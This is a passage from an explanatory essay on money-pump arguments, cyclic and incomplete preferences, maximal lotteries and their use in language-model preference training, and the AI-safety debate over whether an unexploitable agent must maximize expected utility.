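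Such an agent would be almost indistinguishable from one that was indifferent between A, B and C, as the post concedes. Suppose it wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a dollar to get the option it prefers. If a trader could make it accept that risk on every swap, the trader would still need a billion swaps to earn a dollar on average, so refusing protects the agent from almost no loss. The agent would still choose A over B every time, and it would go round the cycle for as long as the swaps were free. If it cared at all about its time, a trader might be able to make it lose time instead.

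An agent could also avoid being pumped for money by using its cyclic preferences only to break ties between options that leave it with the same amount of money. It would never pay a cent to swap one cup of coffee for another it preferred. To be safe from every kind of pump, it would have to rank the cycle below everything else it cared about. That is possible, but the cycle would then affect only choices in which nothing else was at stake. McCulloch's examples were food, sex and avoiding pain, which matter too much to any animal to serve only as tie-breakers.

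Refusing every trade is the surest protection, but an agent that did so would also miss every bargain. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a second requirement, which they called maximal opportunism. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements and still satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions. To show that an agent's choices must fit a ranking, they had to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions. The same conditions also imply the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would choose X over Y whether or not it rains should choose X before knowing the weather.

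Cubitt and Sugden's result is compatible with the upfront pump, which works on an agent that follows its pairwise preferences at every offer. An agent that chooses in some other way can violate the consistency assumptions and remain safe.

Finally, an agent may avoid loss because nobody tries to exploit it. Another forum post, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, lists possible reasons why people don't seem to notice money pumps in everyday life. The right conditions may be too rare or the profits too small, and people may turn away anyone who tries. The post also suggests that pumps might be common but take time, affection or status instead of money. These are guesses, though the idea that people learn to resist fits the experiment in which preference reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds of costly trades.

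### Does a loss prove irrationality?

Some philosophers think the money-pump argument can beg the question. Suppose the drinker's payment is irrational because she ends up with something she likes less than an alternative. Then choosing any of the three cups is irrational for the same reason, because she always prefers another cup to the one she has. A defender of cyclic preferences has already rejected that standard, and the seller's offers give no new reason to accept it. A better objection is that A− is worse than A in one respect and better in none, which even the defender can accept as a reason not to end up with A−.

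To support his view that a loss alone doesn't prove an agent irrational, Rabinowicz also uses a betting example from the philosopher David Christensen, which works as follows if we fill in the details. A woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a hypnotist will visit her tonight and make her too sceptical about rain. She now puts the chance of rain at 75%, but after a visit she would put it at 50%. A bookmaker offers her three deals, each of which she considers fair when he offers it:

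| Deal | If the hypnotist comes | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Today she bets $1 on his visit, to get back $5 | Gains $4 | Loses $1 |
| Today she pays $15 for a ticket worth $20 if it rains, with a refund if he doesn't come | Pays $15 | Gets a refund |
| Tomorrow, if he came, she sells a ticket worth $20 if it rains | Receives $10 | No deal |
| Total | Loses $1 | Loses $1 |

If she sells a ticket tomorrow and it rains, she owes as much on that ticket as she wins on the one she bought, so the weather makes no difference.

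Foresight doesn't help her if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today, because she knows she would accept it even if she refused today's bets. If he adds a ten-cent bonus to each deal, she does better by accepting both of today's bets, but she still loses 70 or 80 cents in total. Yet she is right to distrust her judgement after hypnosis. Rabinowicz argues that if her beliefs can be rational even though a bookmaker can exploit them, perhaps the same is true of cyclic preferences.

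Rabinowicz notes a difference that weakens the comparison. The woman expects someone to damage her judgement overnight, and her loss comes from a disagreement between her present and future selves. The coffee drinker expects her preferences to stay the same.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, discussing Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers, compared such losses to a tax. He argued that the agent never chooses an option when a better one is open to it. At the start, the agent can't choose to refuse every offer, because it can only predict its later choices, not make them. Rabinowicz quotes Levi as saying that changing one's preferences to avoid the tax would be sour grapes. Levi still considered cyclic preferences irrational, but for the older reason that they leave the agent without a rational choice when all the options are offered at once.

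An agent can also avoid every loss and still be accused of irrationality. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, observes that long-standing objections to the money pump only show how to escape exploitation and don't remove the flaw that the argument was meant to expose. The resolute drinker, for example, keeps her ten cents, but her preferences are still cyclic. Levy adds that similar objections apply to a newer version of the argument that doesn't depend on a series of offers over time.

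### Deciding on all the offers together

Rabinowicz answered Levi by changing the example. In the new version, the agent could settle all its answers at the start, so it could choose to refuse every offer. It loses money because it considers each offer only when the seller makes it, and never considers refusing them all. Levi replied that ignoring options it knows it has makes an agent irrational, whatever its preferences. Rabinowicz thought this demanded too much, because almost any choice has more detailed versions that nobody stops to consider.

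Rabinowicz compares money pumps with betting schemes like the bookmaker's, and concludes that they can exploit a competent agent only if it makes its decisions separately. If it considered all the offers together, it could see that refusing them all was better than paying to end up with what it already had. He therefore treats the money pump as advice to avoid cyclic preferences only for agents that will make their decisions separately.

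Most agents will have to decide many things one at a time. Twenty yes-or-no offers allow more than a million plans. A plan is also useless if the agent can't stick to it or doesn't know what offers are coming. A rule based on memory needs less foresight but requires a record of everything the agent has turned down.

An agent with cyclic preferences can reliably keep what it has only by following a rule that covers whole courses of action, unless it uses the cycle just to break ties. The drinker who keeps A for free still prefers C to A, and she would take C if that were the seller's only offer. But in the money pump, her plan or memory overrides that preference. The rule also has to settle which cup she should aim for when she could end up with any of the three, since her preferences between pairs of cups don't settle this.

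## How can an agent choose from a menu when its preferences are cyclic?

When the coffee drinker can have any of the three cups, she prefers another cup to whichever one she picks. Davidson and colleagues thought this alone made such preferences irrational. Later theorists looked for rules that an agent with cyclic preferences could follow. Some only narrow the menu, while under others the agent chooses at random with particular probabilities. Researchers now use these random rules to train language models on the judgements of people who disagree.

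### Ruling out options

Gustafsson discusses the uncovered-choice rule, which Thomas Schwartz stated in 1990. Say that one option beats another if the agent prefers it. Y covers X if Y beats X and also beats everything on the menu that X beats. The agent may choose any option that nothing covers. If the seller's offers could leave the drinker with A, A− (cup A less ten cents), B or C, the rule excludes only A−:

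| Option | What it beats | What beats it | Does anything cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | No, because C doesn't beat B |
| A− | B | A, C | Yes, A does, because A also beats B |
| B | C | A, A− | No, because neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | A, A− | B | No, because B doesn't beat A |

A rule Schwartz proposed in 1970 would have let her pay. It allows the agent to choose anything in the smallest group of options that nothing outside the group beats. A− beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A beats A−, so the smallest such group is the whole menu.

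The uncovered-choice rule protects the drinker only while she can still have A for free. Once her swaps have left her with B, the menu contains only A− and B, and nothing covers A−. The rule also doesn't help her decide between A, B and C, because it depends on which cup she prefers in each pair but not on how strongly she prefers it.

### A number for each pair

In 1982, the mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed a theory that takes strength into account. Instead of giving each option a number, it gives each pair of options a number φ(X, Y), which is positive if the agent prefers X to Y. Swapping the two options changes the sign, so φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). An ordinary utility function is the special case in which φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y), as *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out. In that case the strengths add up:

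φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) = φ(A, C)

In a cycle they can't, because the left side is positive and the right side is negative.

The theory also covers lotteries. If lottery p gives option a with probability p(a), and lottery q gives option b with probability q(b), then:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a, b)

The sum runs over every pair of options. A function with these properties is skew-symmetric and bilinear, so the theory is called SSB utility.

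Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that three conditions are enough for an agent's preferences over lotteries to fit the theory:

- Continuity: a small enough change in the probabilities never removes a strict preference.
- Convexity: mixing lotteries preserves preferences, so an agent that prefers both p and q to r also prefers any mixture of p and q to r.
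- Symmetry: a more technical condition on which lotteries the agent is indifferent between. Fishburn was unsure whether to regard it as a testable claim or a convention.

SSB theory assumes neither transitivity nor independence, which says that someone who prefers p to q must also prefer a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r. Economists still use the theory. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) proves that when people with SSB preferences buy chances of receiving various objects, the market always has an equilibrium.

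SSB utility is closely related to regret theory, which Loomes and colleagues tested in their experiment with numbered tickets. The invented weights used to illustrate regret theory were values of φ. No utility function could produce them, because one large gap counted for more than the two smaller gaps that made it up. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) compares two options by taking φ for their results in each state of the world and averaging over the states. In the experiment, each ticket number was a state. If each option instead had its own independent draw, the probability of any pair of prizes would be p(a) · q(b), and the average would be the formula for lotteries above, so regret theory and SSB utility would agree.

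*Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) shows that the theory also covers someone who always prefers the lottery more likely to give the better result. A player choosing between Poddiakov's four dice uses this rule.

### The unbeaten mixture

If an agent with SSB preferences can choose at random, there is always some mixture that it likes at least as much as any other. The proof treats the choice as a game in which one player picks a lottery p and another picks a lottery q from the same menu. The first player scores φ(p, q) and the second scores −φ(p, q).

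1. Let v be the highest score that the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does.
2. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the second player can stop the first from scoring more than v. The second player can therefore guarantee a score of −v.
3. The game is the same from both sides, so the second player can also guarantee exactly as much as the first, which is v.
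4. So v = −v, which means v = 0.

The first player therefore has at least one lottery p such that φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q. Such lotteries are now called maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras described them in 1965, and Fishburn studied them in 1984.

Suppose each of the drinker's three preferences has strength 1, so φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1. An equal mixture of the cups scores (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 against A, because A ties with itself, B loses to A by 1, and C beats A by 1. By symmetry, the mixture also ties with B and C. Every other mixture loses to at least one cup. If she chooses the cups with probabilities a, b and c, she needs c ≥ b to avoid losing to A, a ≥ c to avoid losing to B, and b ≥ a to avoid losing to C. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal.

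Now add A−. Let it be worse than A by a small amount e, better than B by 1 − e, and worse than C by 1 + e:

| Cup she draws from the equal mixture | Score against A− |
|---|---|
| A | e |
| B | −(1 − e) |
| C | 1 + e |
| Average | e |

The equal mixture ties with each of the other three cups and beats A− by e, so it also beats any mixture that includes A−. A drinker who chose a maximal lottery would therefore never choose to pay.

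In the upfront pump, she could roll a die at the start to decide whether to keep A, take B or take C. She would then keep her ten cents, as long as she had the self-control to stick to the result.

Brandl and Brandt are more optimistic. They argue that an agent that could choose any mixture would pick its favourite and never be tempted to exchange it. They also quote Fishburn's complaint that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world". But their reply works only until the die lands. The drinker then has a particular cup and prefers one of the others to it by the full strength of 1, so a new seller could start another pump.

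The reply works better for goods that can be divided, because their mixtures never have to turn into a single option. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates rank four proposals for a national budget:

| Number of delegates | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 25 | Proposals 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 20 | Proposals 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 45 | Proposals 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 10 | Proposals 4, 2, 3, 1 |

Proposal 1 beats Proposal 2 by 70 votes to 30, Proposal 2 beats Proposal 3 by 55 to 45, and Proposal 3 beats Proposal 1 by 55 to 45. If we use the margins of 40, 10 and 10 as values of φ, the maximal lottery is one-sixth Proposal 1, one-sixth Proposal 2 and two-thirds Proposal 3. In any cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Proposal 3 gets the largest share because the margin between Proposals 1 and 2 is the largest. The three proposals give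 health 20%, 40% and 30% of the budget, so a budget mixed in these shares gives it 30%. The delegates can adopt that budget without drawing lots.

This works only if people value a blend as they would value a lottery between its parts. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this rules out cases in which extra money for a department does less and less good. The condition also fails for the coffee, since mixing the three cups in a jug would give three cups with two lumps each, which is B.

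Choosing maximal lotteries is consistent in ways that other responses to a cycle are not. In the budget example, withdrawing Proposal 4 would leave the result unchanged. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that any voting rule meeting two consistency conditions must return all the maximal lotteries. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters reach the same result separately, they also reach it together. Composition-consistency prevents anyone from manipulating the result by adding proposals very similar to existing ones.

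### Majority cycles in language-model training

Developers who train language models on human preferences face the same problem as the budget delegates. In the standard method, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response y a score r(y). The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

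The language model then learns to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose three people rank three responses in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Majorities then prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. This is a cycle, as in McCulloch's election, and no set of scores can match all three majorities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's own cyclic answers can arise in the same way, from competing orderings within the model.

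Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, a reward score can match the majority preference between every two responses if and only if those majority preferences contain no cycle. When they simulated different divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% produced a cycle. With at least three people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

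That result depends on how people's rankings vary. Liu and colleagues assume that each person draws a ranking at random, and that no response is more than a fixed number of times as likely as another to be ranked first. This assumption makes sense for a request for a poem or an opinion, where many responses are about equally good, but less sense for an arithmetic problem, where almost everyone prefers the right answer to any wrong one.

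A cycle also does little harm if it involves only poor responses. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so a reward model could still rank the fourth first. Cycles are more serious when no response beats all the others. Under the same assumptions, the chance that such a winner exists also falls towards zero, though more slowly. With three people, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about a tenth as likely.

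Cycles are easy to find in data when the "voters" are very different. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which of two language models was better, using results from a test covering 57 subjects. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. But it searched every set of three measures and many sets of models, and the voters were not people, so the result is weak evidence of how often human judgements form cycles.

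### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a method that doesn't need a score for each response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in two steps. Developers first train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. They then look for a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives its responses, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

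π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

The function P − ½ is positive when people usually prefer the first response, and it changes sign when the two responses swap places. So it is a version of φ, and the solution is a maximal lottery. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

An example from Munos and colleagues shows how this differs from maximizing a reward. There are three responses and three groups of people. Group 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, Group 2 always prefers 1 to 3, and Group 3 always prefers 3 to 2. Between any other two responses, people in each group choose at random. Suppose Group 1 is slightly smaller or larger than the other two, which are equal in size:

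| Size of Group 1 | Maximizing the reward | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3% of people | Always response 1 | 33.8% response 1, 33.8% response 2, 32.3% response 3 |
| 34.3% of people | Always response 2 | 32.8% response 1, 32.8% response 2, 34.3% response 3 |

A shift of two percentage points changes which response maximizes reward but barely affects the Nash solution. In the first row, the reward maximizer always gives response 1, although people would choose response 2 over it 66% of the time.

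Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash solution mixes responses exactly when no response wins a majority against each of the others. Otherwise, it always gives the winning response. Mixing preserves some variety for people with minority tastes, but two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different game, in which one player moves first.

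If a model trains against its current policy, it can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. Munos and colleagues instead train it against a blend of its current and initial policies. A response becomes more likely if it wins more than half of its comparisons with that opponent, with an adjustment to keep the model close to its initial policy. For a simplified version, they prove that the policy's distance from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

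Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarizing text, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to a reward-trained model 59.8% of the time, but preferred the version trained only against its current self to that same model 48.9% of the time. The researchers say they did not intend to show that their method was superior, because the two approaches used different models of human preferences.

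### General preference models

A preference model that processes responses in pairs needs 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair among 100 responses, while a reward model needs only 100 scores. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid most of the extra computation by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score.

With two numbers per response, we can draw each response as an arrow from the centre of a circle. If two arrows end at (a, b) and (c, d), the first response's score against the second is ad − bc. When both arrows have length 1, this is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second. Three such arrows 120° apart form a cycle, in which each scores about 0.87 against the next. Using this score in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the difference in rewards gives each response about a 70% chance of beating the next.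 If every arrow instead ends at (r, 1), the score is the difference between the two values of r, and the method reduces to an ordinary reward model. With enough numbers per response, the method can represent any pattern of preferences.

Zhang and colleagues compared this general preference model with a reward model on four datasets that they had built to contain cycles among criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and the reward model between 50.0% and 62.9%. Because a reward model gives each response a single score, it can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, or about 67%. Three of its four results were close to that maximum, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as guessing at random. The experiment shows that the general preference model can learn cycles, but not that cycles are common.

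The results on ordinary data were more mixed. On RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, the general preference model averaged 82.29% and the reward model 74.85% when both had two billion parameters. With eight billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 91.90% against 90.56%. When Zhang and colleagues used each model to train a language model, the general preference model gave a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges the answers. But the answers were also longer every time, and after a correction for length, the general preference model did worse in 10 of the 12.

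The arrows also cannot represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle, even if that response is correct and the other three are wrong in different ways. An arrow beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and three arrows in a cycle never fit into half a turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) proves that adding more numbers solves this case, but that for any fixed quantity of numbers there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by another response.

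One solution is to add an ordinary reward to the cyclic score. The correct response can then have a reward high enough to beat the other three, while those three still beat one another in a cycle. With a two-billion-parameter network, this improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.23%. A language model trained using the combined score reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, well above models trained on either kind of score alone. The training also introduced the ranking first and the cycles gradually, so the schedule may explain some of that improvement.

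### Two meanings of "unexploitable"

Researchers who use Nash learning sometimes say that it makes a model impossible to exploit. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, describes a well-aligned policy as one that competing policies cannot exploit, meaning that no rival's answers would win more than half of the comparisons. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) similarly describes the aim as winning on average against any opponent, although the best possible result against an identical opponent is a tie. Safety from money pumps is a different kind of protection. It means that no series of trades can make an agent pay for something it could have kept for free.

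An agent can have either kind of protection without the other. Take the three responses from Munos and colleagues' example, with Group 1 slightly smaller than the others:

| Agent | Can a rival answer win more than half the time? | Can a series of trades cause a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the responses 1-2-3 and always gives response 1 | Yes, response 2 wins 66% of the time | No |
| Draws from the maximal lottery, then pays to swap whenever the majority prefers another response | No, if the rival can't see the draw | Yes |
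| Draws from the maximal lottery and keeps the result | No, if the rival can't see the draw | No |

A language model that answers a single question makes no trades, so training it to a Nash equilibrium neither creates a money pump nor protects against one. But an assistant that kept revising its work, replacing its draft whenever a preference model favoured a new one, could go from response 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It would use computing time at every step and end with the draft it started with.

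## Must an unexploitable AI maximize a single utility function?

Writers on AI safety have often argued that an unexploitable AI would have to act as if it maximized expected utility. If they are right, such an AI could have neither cyclic preferences nor preferential gaps, because a single utility function can't represent either. But gaps are much easier to defend than cycles, because an agent with gaps can follow a rule that protects it from exploitation without ever acting against its preferences.

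### The coherence argument

The coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent doesn't act as if it maximized expected utility, some series of offers would lead it to a dominated outcome.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI would avoid dominated outcomes.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI would act as if it maximized expected utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) traces the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it. Omohundro's example was a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

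Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, extends the idea from cycles to rates of exchange. Alice makes three trades:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She bought two oranges for four apples each and sold one for two apples and another for three. The trades left her with the same number of oranges and three fewer apples. To rule out such losses, she would have to trade as if each fruit had a consistent value relative to the others, and a utility function is a list of such values.

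Yudkowsky admits that his examples are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs. He points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument. *Coherence theorems*, on Arbital, the website for which he wrote the essay, applies the name to two kinds of result. Some would show that an agent without a consistent ranking must follow a dominated strategy. Others show only that decisions with certain properties match a particular mathematical structure, which isn't enough to support the first premise.

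### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems of the kind the argument needs. He went through the results that its supporters usually cite:

| Theorem | What it proves | Why it doesn't support the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that meet four conditions fit expected utility | It has no link to dominated outcomes |
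| Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other conditions | They have no link to dominated outcomes |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't concern preferences |
| Dutch book theorems | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss | They place no limits on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

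Money pumps could fill the gap, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. His pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps could escape them too. When the agent's preferences are cyclic, the upfront pump doesn't need to assume completeness, because it uses only strict preferences.

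### The dispute over completeness

One defender of the argument replied online that the missing steps were easy to supply. A trader can exploit a cycle, so the agent's preferences must be transitive. If the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction is useful, so the agent's preferences must also be complete. The complete class theorem then applies.

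Thornley answered that the exploitability of cycles shows only that preferences must be acyclic, whereas expected utility requires them to be transitive. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Whether a trader can exploit this agent depends on why the last preference is missing. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and C, and starts with C. It pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A, then accepts a dollar to go back to C, because a dollar is enough to break a tie. It ends up with C again, a dollar poorer. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between A and C, a dollar may not be enough to make it prefer C, so it can keep A.

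Another participant produced a short theorem. Suppose an agent puts a single price on every possible switch between two states of the world, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, it would have to be paid to go from the third back to the first. Thornley acknowledged that this is a genuine theorem about money pumps. But it assumes completeness, as its author pointed out, because an agent that puts a single price on every switch has no preferential gaps.

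The defender also objected that even a rock avoids exploitation, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that does so without maximizing expected utility. Thornley replied that we can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. A better example from the discussion is an agent that collects apples and bananas. It prefers one collection to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. It may refuse to swap an apple for a banana, but if it also cares about money, it could still accept a banana plus $10,000 for the apple.

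### A rule for preferential gaps

Thornley proposes that agents with preferential gaps follow the same memory rule that kept the dean from exploiting the professor. Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

Suppose an AI assistant has booked its user a hotel room near the station (A). It has no preference between this room and one by the beach (B), and a $10 discount on either wouldn't change that. It prefers A to the same station room at $10 more (A−), and it also has a gap between A− and B. A travel agent offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−:

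| First offer | Second offer | Result | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | None | A | Yes |
| Take B | Keep B | B | Yes |
| Take B | Take A− | A− | No, because the assistant gave up A |

The rule excludes only the dominated result. The assistant loses nothing by refusing A−, since it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley showed that the rule never conflicts with the preferences of an agent that knows in advance what it will be offered, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the assistant turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the assistant prefers X to Y. That conflicts with its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X, and an assistant that looked ahead would have taken X instead of reaching this choice.

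With cyclic preferences, the proof fails at the appeal to transitivity. The coffee drinker, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, runs into trouble even when every swap is free:

| Offer | What she does under the rule | Turned down so far |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | Takes C, which she prefers | A |
| B for C | Keeps C, because she gave up A, which she prefers to B | A, B |
| A for C | Takes A, because she turned down B, which she prefers to C | A, B, C |

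She acts against her preferences at the second and third offers. By the end she has turned down all three cups, so the rule forbids all of them: B because of A, C because of B, and A because of C. She must break the rule at the next offer.

This can't happen to an agent with acyclic preferences. Among any finite number of options it has turned down, at least one isn't worse than any of the others, by the agent's own preferences. Otherwise we could keep going from each option to a better one until we came back to an earlier one, which would be a cycle. The rule never forbids that option, even if the agent can no longer get it.

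### Petersen's proof

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results. An agent is invulnerable in this sense if its preferences neither force it nor allow it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The main condition is Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura: no chain of weak preferences (≽) may lead back to its starting point if any link in it is a strict preference. This is stronger than acyclicity and weaker than transitivity:

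| Preferences | Acyclic? | Suzumura consistent? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | No | No | No |
| A ≻ B ≻ C, and A ∼ C | Yes | No | No |
| A ≻ B ≻ C, and A ∥ C | Yes | Yes | No |
| A ≻ A−, and B ∥ both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Petersen's agents follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. They discard a plan if they now prefer another, or if they rank it equal to a discarded plan. Among the remaining plans, they avoid any that was worse than another remaining plan when both were available. If they know what they will be offered, they never end up with something worse than another result they could have reached, whether they make a new plan at each step or use backward induction. With backward induction, this also holds when they are uncertain about events, but backward induction isn't enough without the memory of earlier plans.

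Cyclic agents fail the condition at the outset, so these results give them no protection.

A set of utility functions can represent an agent with gaps. For the hotel assistant, two functions with invented numbers are enough:

| | Station room (A) | Station room at $10 more (A−) | Beach room (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Second function | 10 | 9 | 15 |

The assistant prefers one room to another only if both functions rank it higher. Both rank A above A−, but they differ on where B ranks. No set of functions can produce a cycle in this way, because every function would have to rank the options in a cycle, which is impossible.

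John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that such an agent only postpones the problem by a moment, because it picks one plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen had already discussed a similar worry in the original article, with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Petersen also replied to Wentworth that an agent with incomplete preferences might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

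Wentworth is right that we could describe each journey as maximizing one utility function. But the function may differ between journeys, so we couldn't use a single function to predict what the agent would do. Wentworth's main concern was whether gaps in an AI's preferences could keep it willing to be shut down, which depends on what the AI does after choosing a plan.

### When the AI doesn't know what comes next

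These defences mostly assume that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered. Thornley later commented that he had become less convinced that this assumption was reasonable when predicting what advanced AI would do. His example was an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. A trader first lets it choose between A and C. If it picks C, the trader charges it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, leaving it two cents poorer than if it had picked A first. An agent that foresaw these trades would pick A, but one that didn't might pick C. Thornley concluded that there may be a reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences after all.

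The memory rule would also prevent this loss. After turning down A, the agent would refuse to pay for B because it likes B less than A. But refusing would go against its preferences, since it prefers B to C by more than a penny.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, this conflict disappears, and the agent doesn't need foresight as long as it can always keep what it has. To see why, assume it has H, which isn't worse than anything it has turned down, and someone offers it X, which it prefers to H. The rule would forbid X only if the agent had turned down some Y that it preferred to X. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer Y to H, which contradicts the assumption about H. So it can take X, and X isn't worse than anything it has turned down either. If it doesn't prefer X to H, it can keep H. The same reasoning applies to each new offer, so the agent can face any number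 of surprise offers without ending up with something worse than an option it gave up.

The agent does lose some freedom. Suppose the hotel assistant swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and the travel agent then offers A−. The assistant has no preference between A− and B, but it must keep B. An observer might conclude that it preferred the beach room to the more expensive station room. Petersen calls this narrowing of choice trammelling, and shows that it is limited when the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. In that case, at least one option from each group always remains open. Here the groups are the two station rooms and the beach room, so the choice between A and B stays open however many unexpected offers arrive.

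### The other two conditions

An agent with complete and transitive preferences maximizes expected utility only if its preferences also satisfy independence and continuity. Yudkowsky illustrates independence with a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss added, which decides whether the person gets their chosen option or nothing.

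A trader can use a switch with two positions, one for the certain $1 million and one for the gamble on $5 million. The switch starts at the certain $1 million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move it to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can violate independence without being exploitable. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and each choice depends only on what it can still get. A resolute agent gives up the second condition. It pays one penny to move the switch, then leaves it there because that was the plan.

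The post also claims that predicting one's later choices is enough to avoid exploitation, which is too strong. Suppose the switch starts at the gamble, and the person knows that if the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to move it to the certain million for a penny. The person predicts that they would accept. Before the toss, they would rather keep the gamble, so they would pay a penny to have the switch locked. Like the coffee drinker in the upfront pump, they would be paying for something they could have kept by refusing a later offer.

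Philosophers are still finding new pumps of this sort. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that agents are exploitable under very general conditions if they care whether the odds they face are known or unknown. This doesn't contradict Petersen's proof, which covers only agents with exact probabilities.

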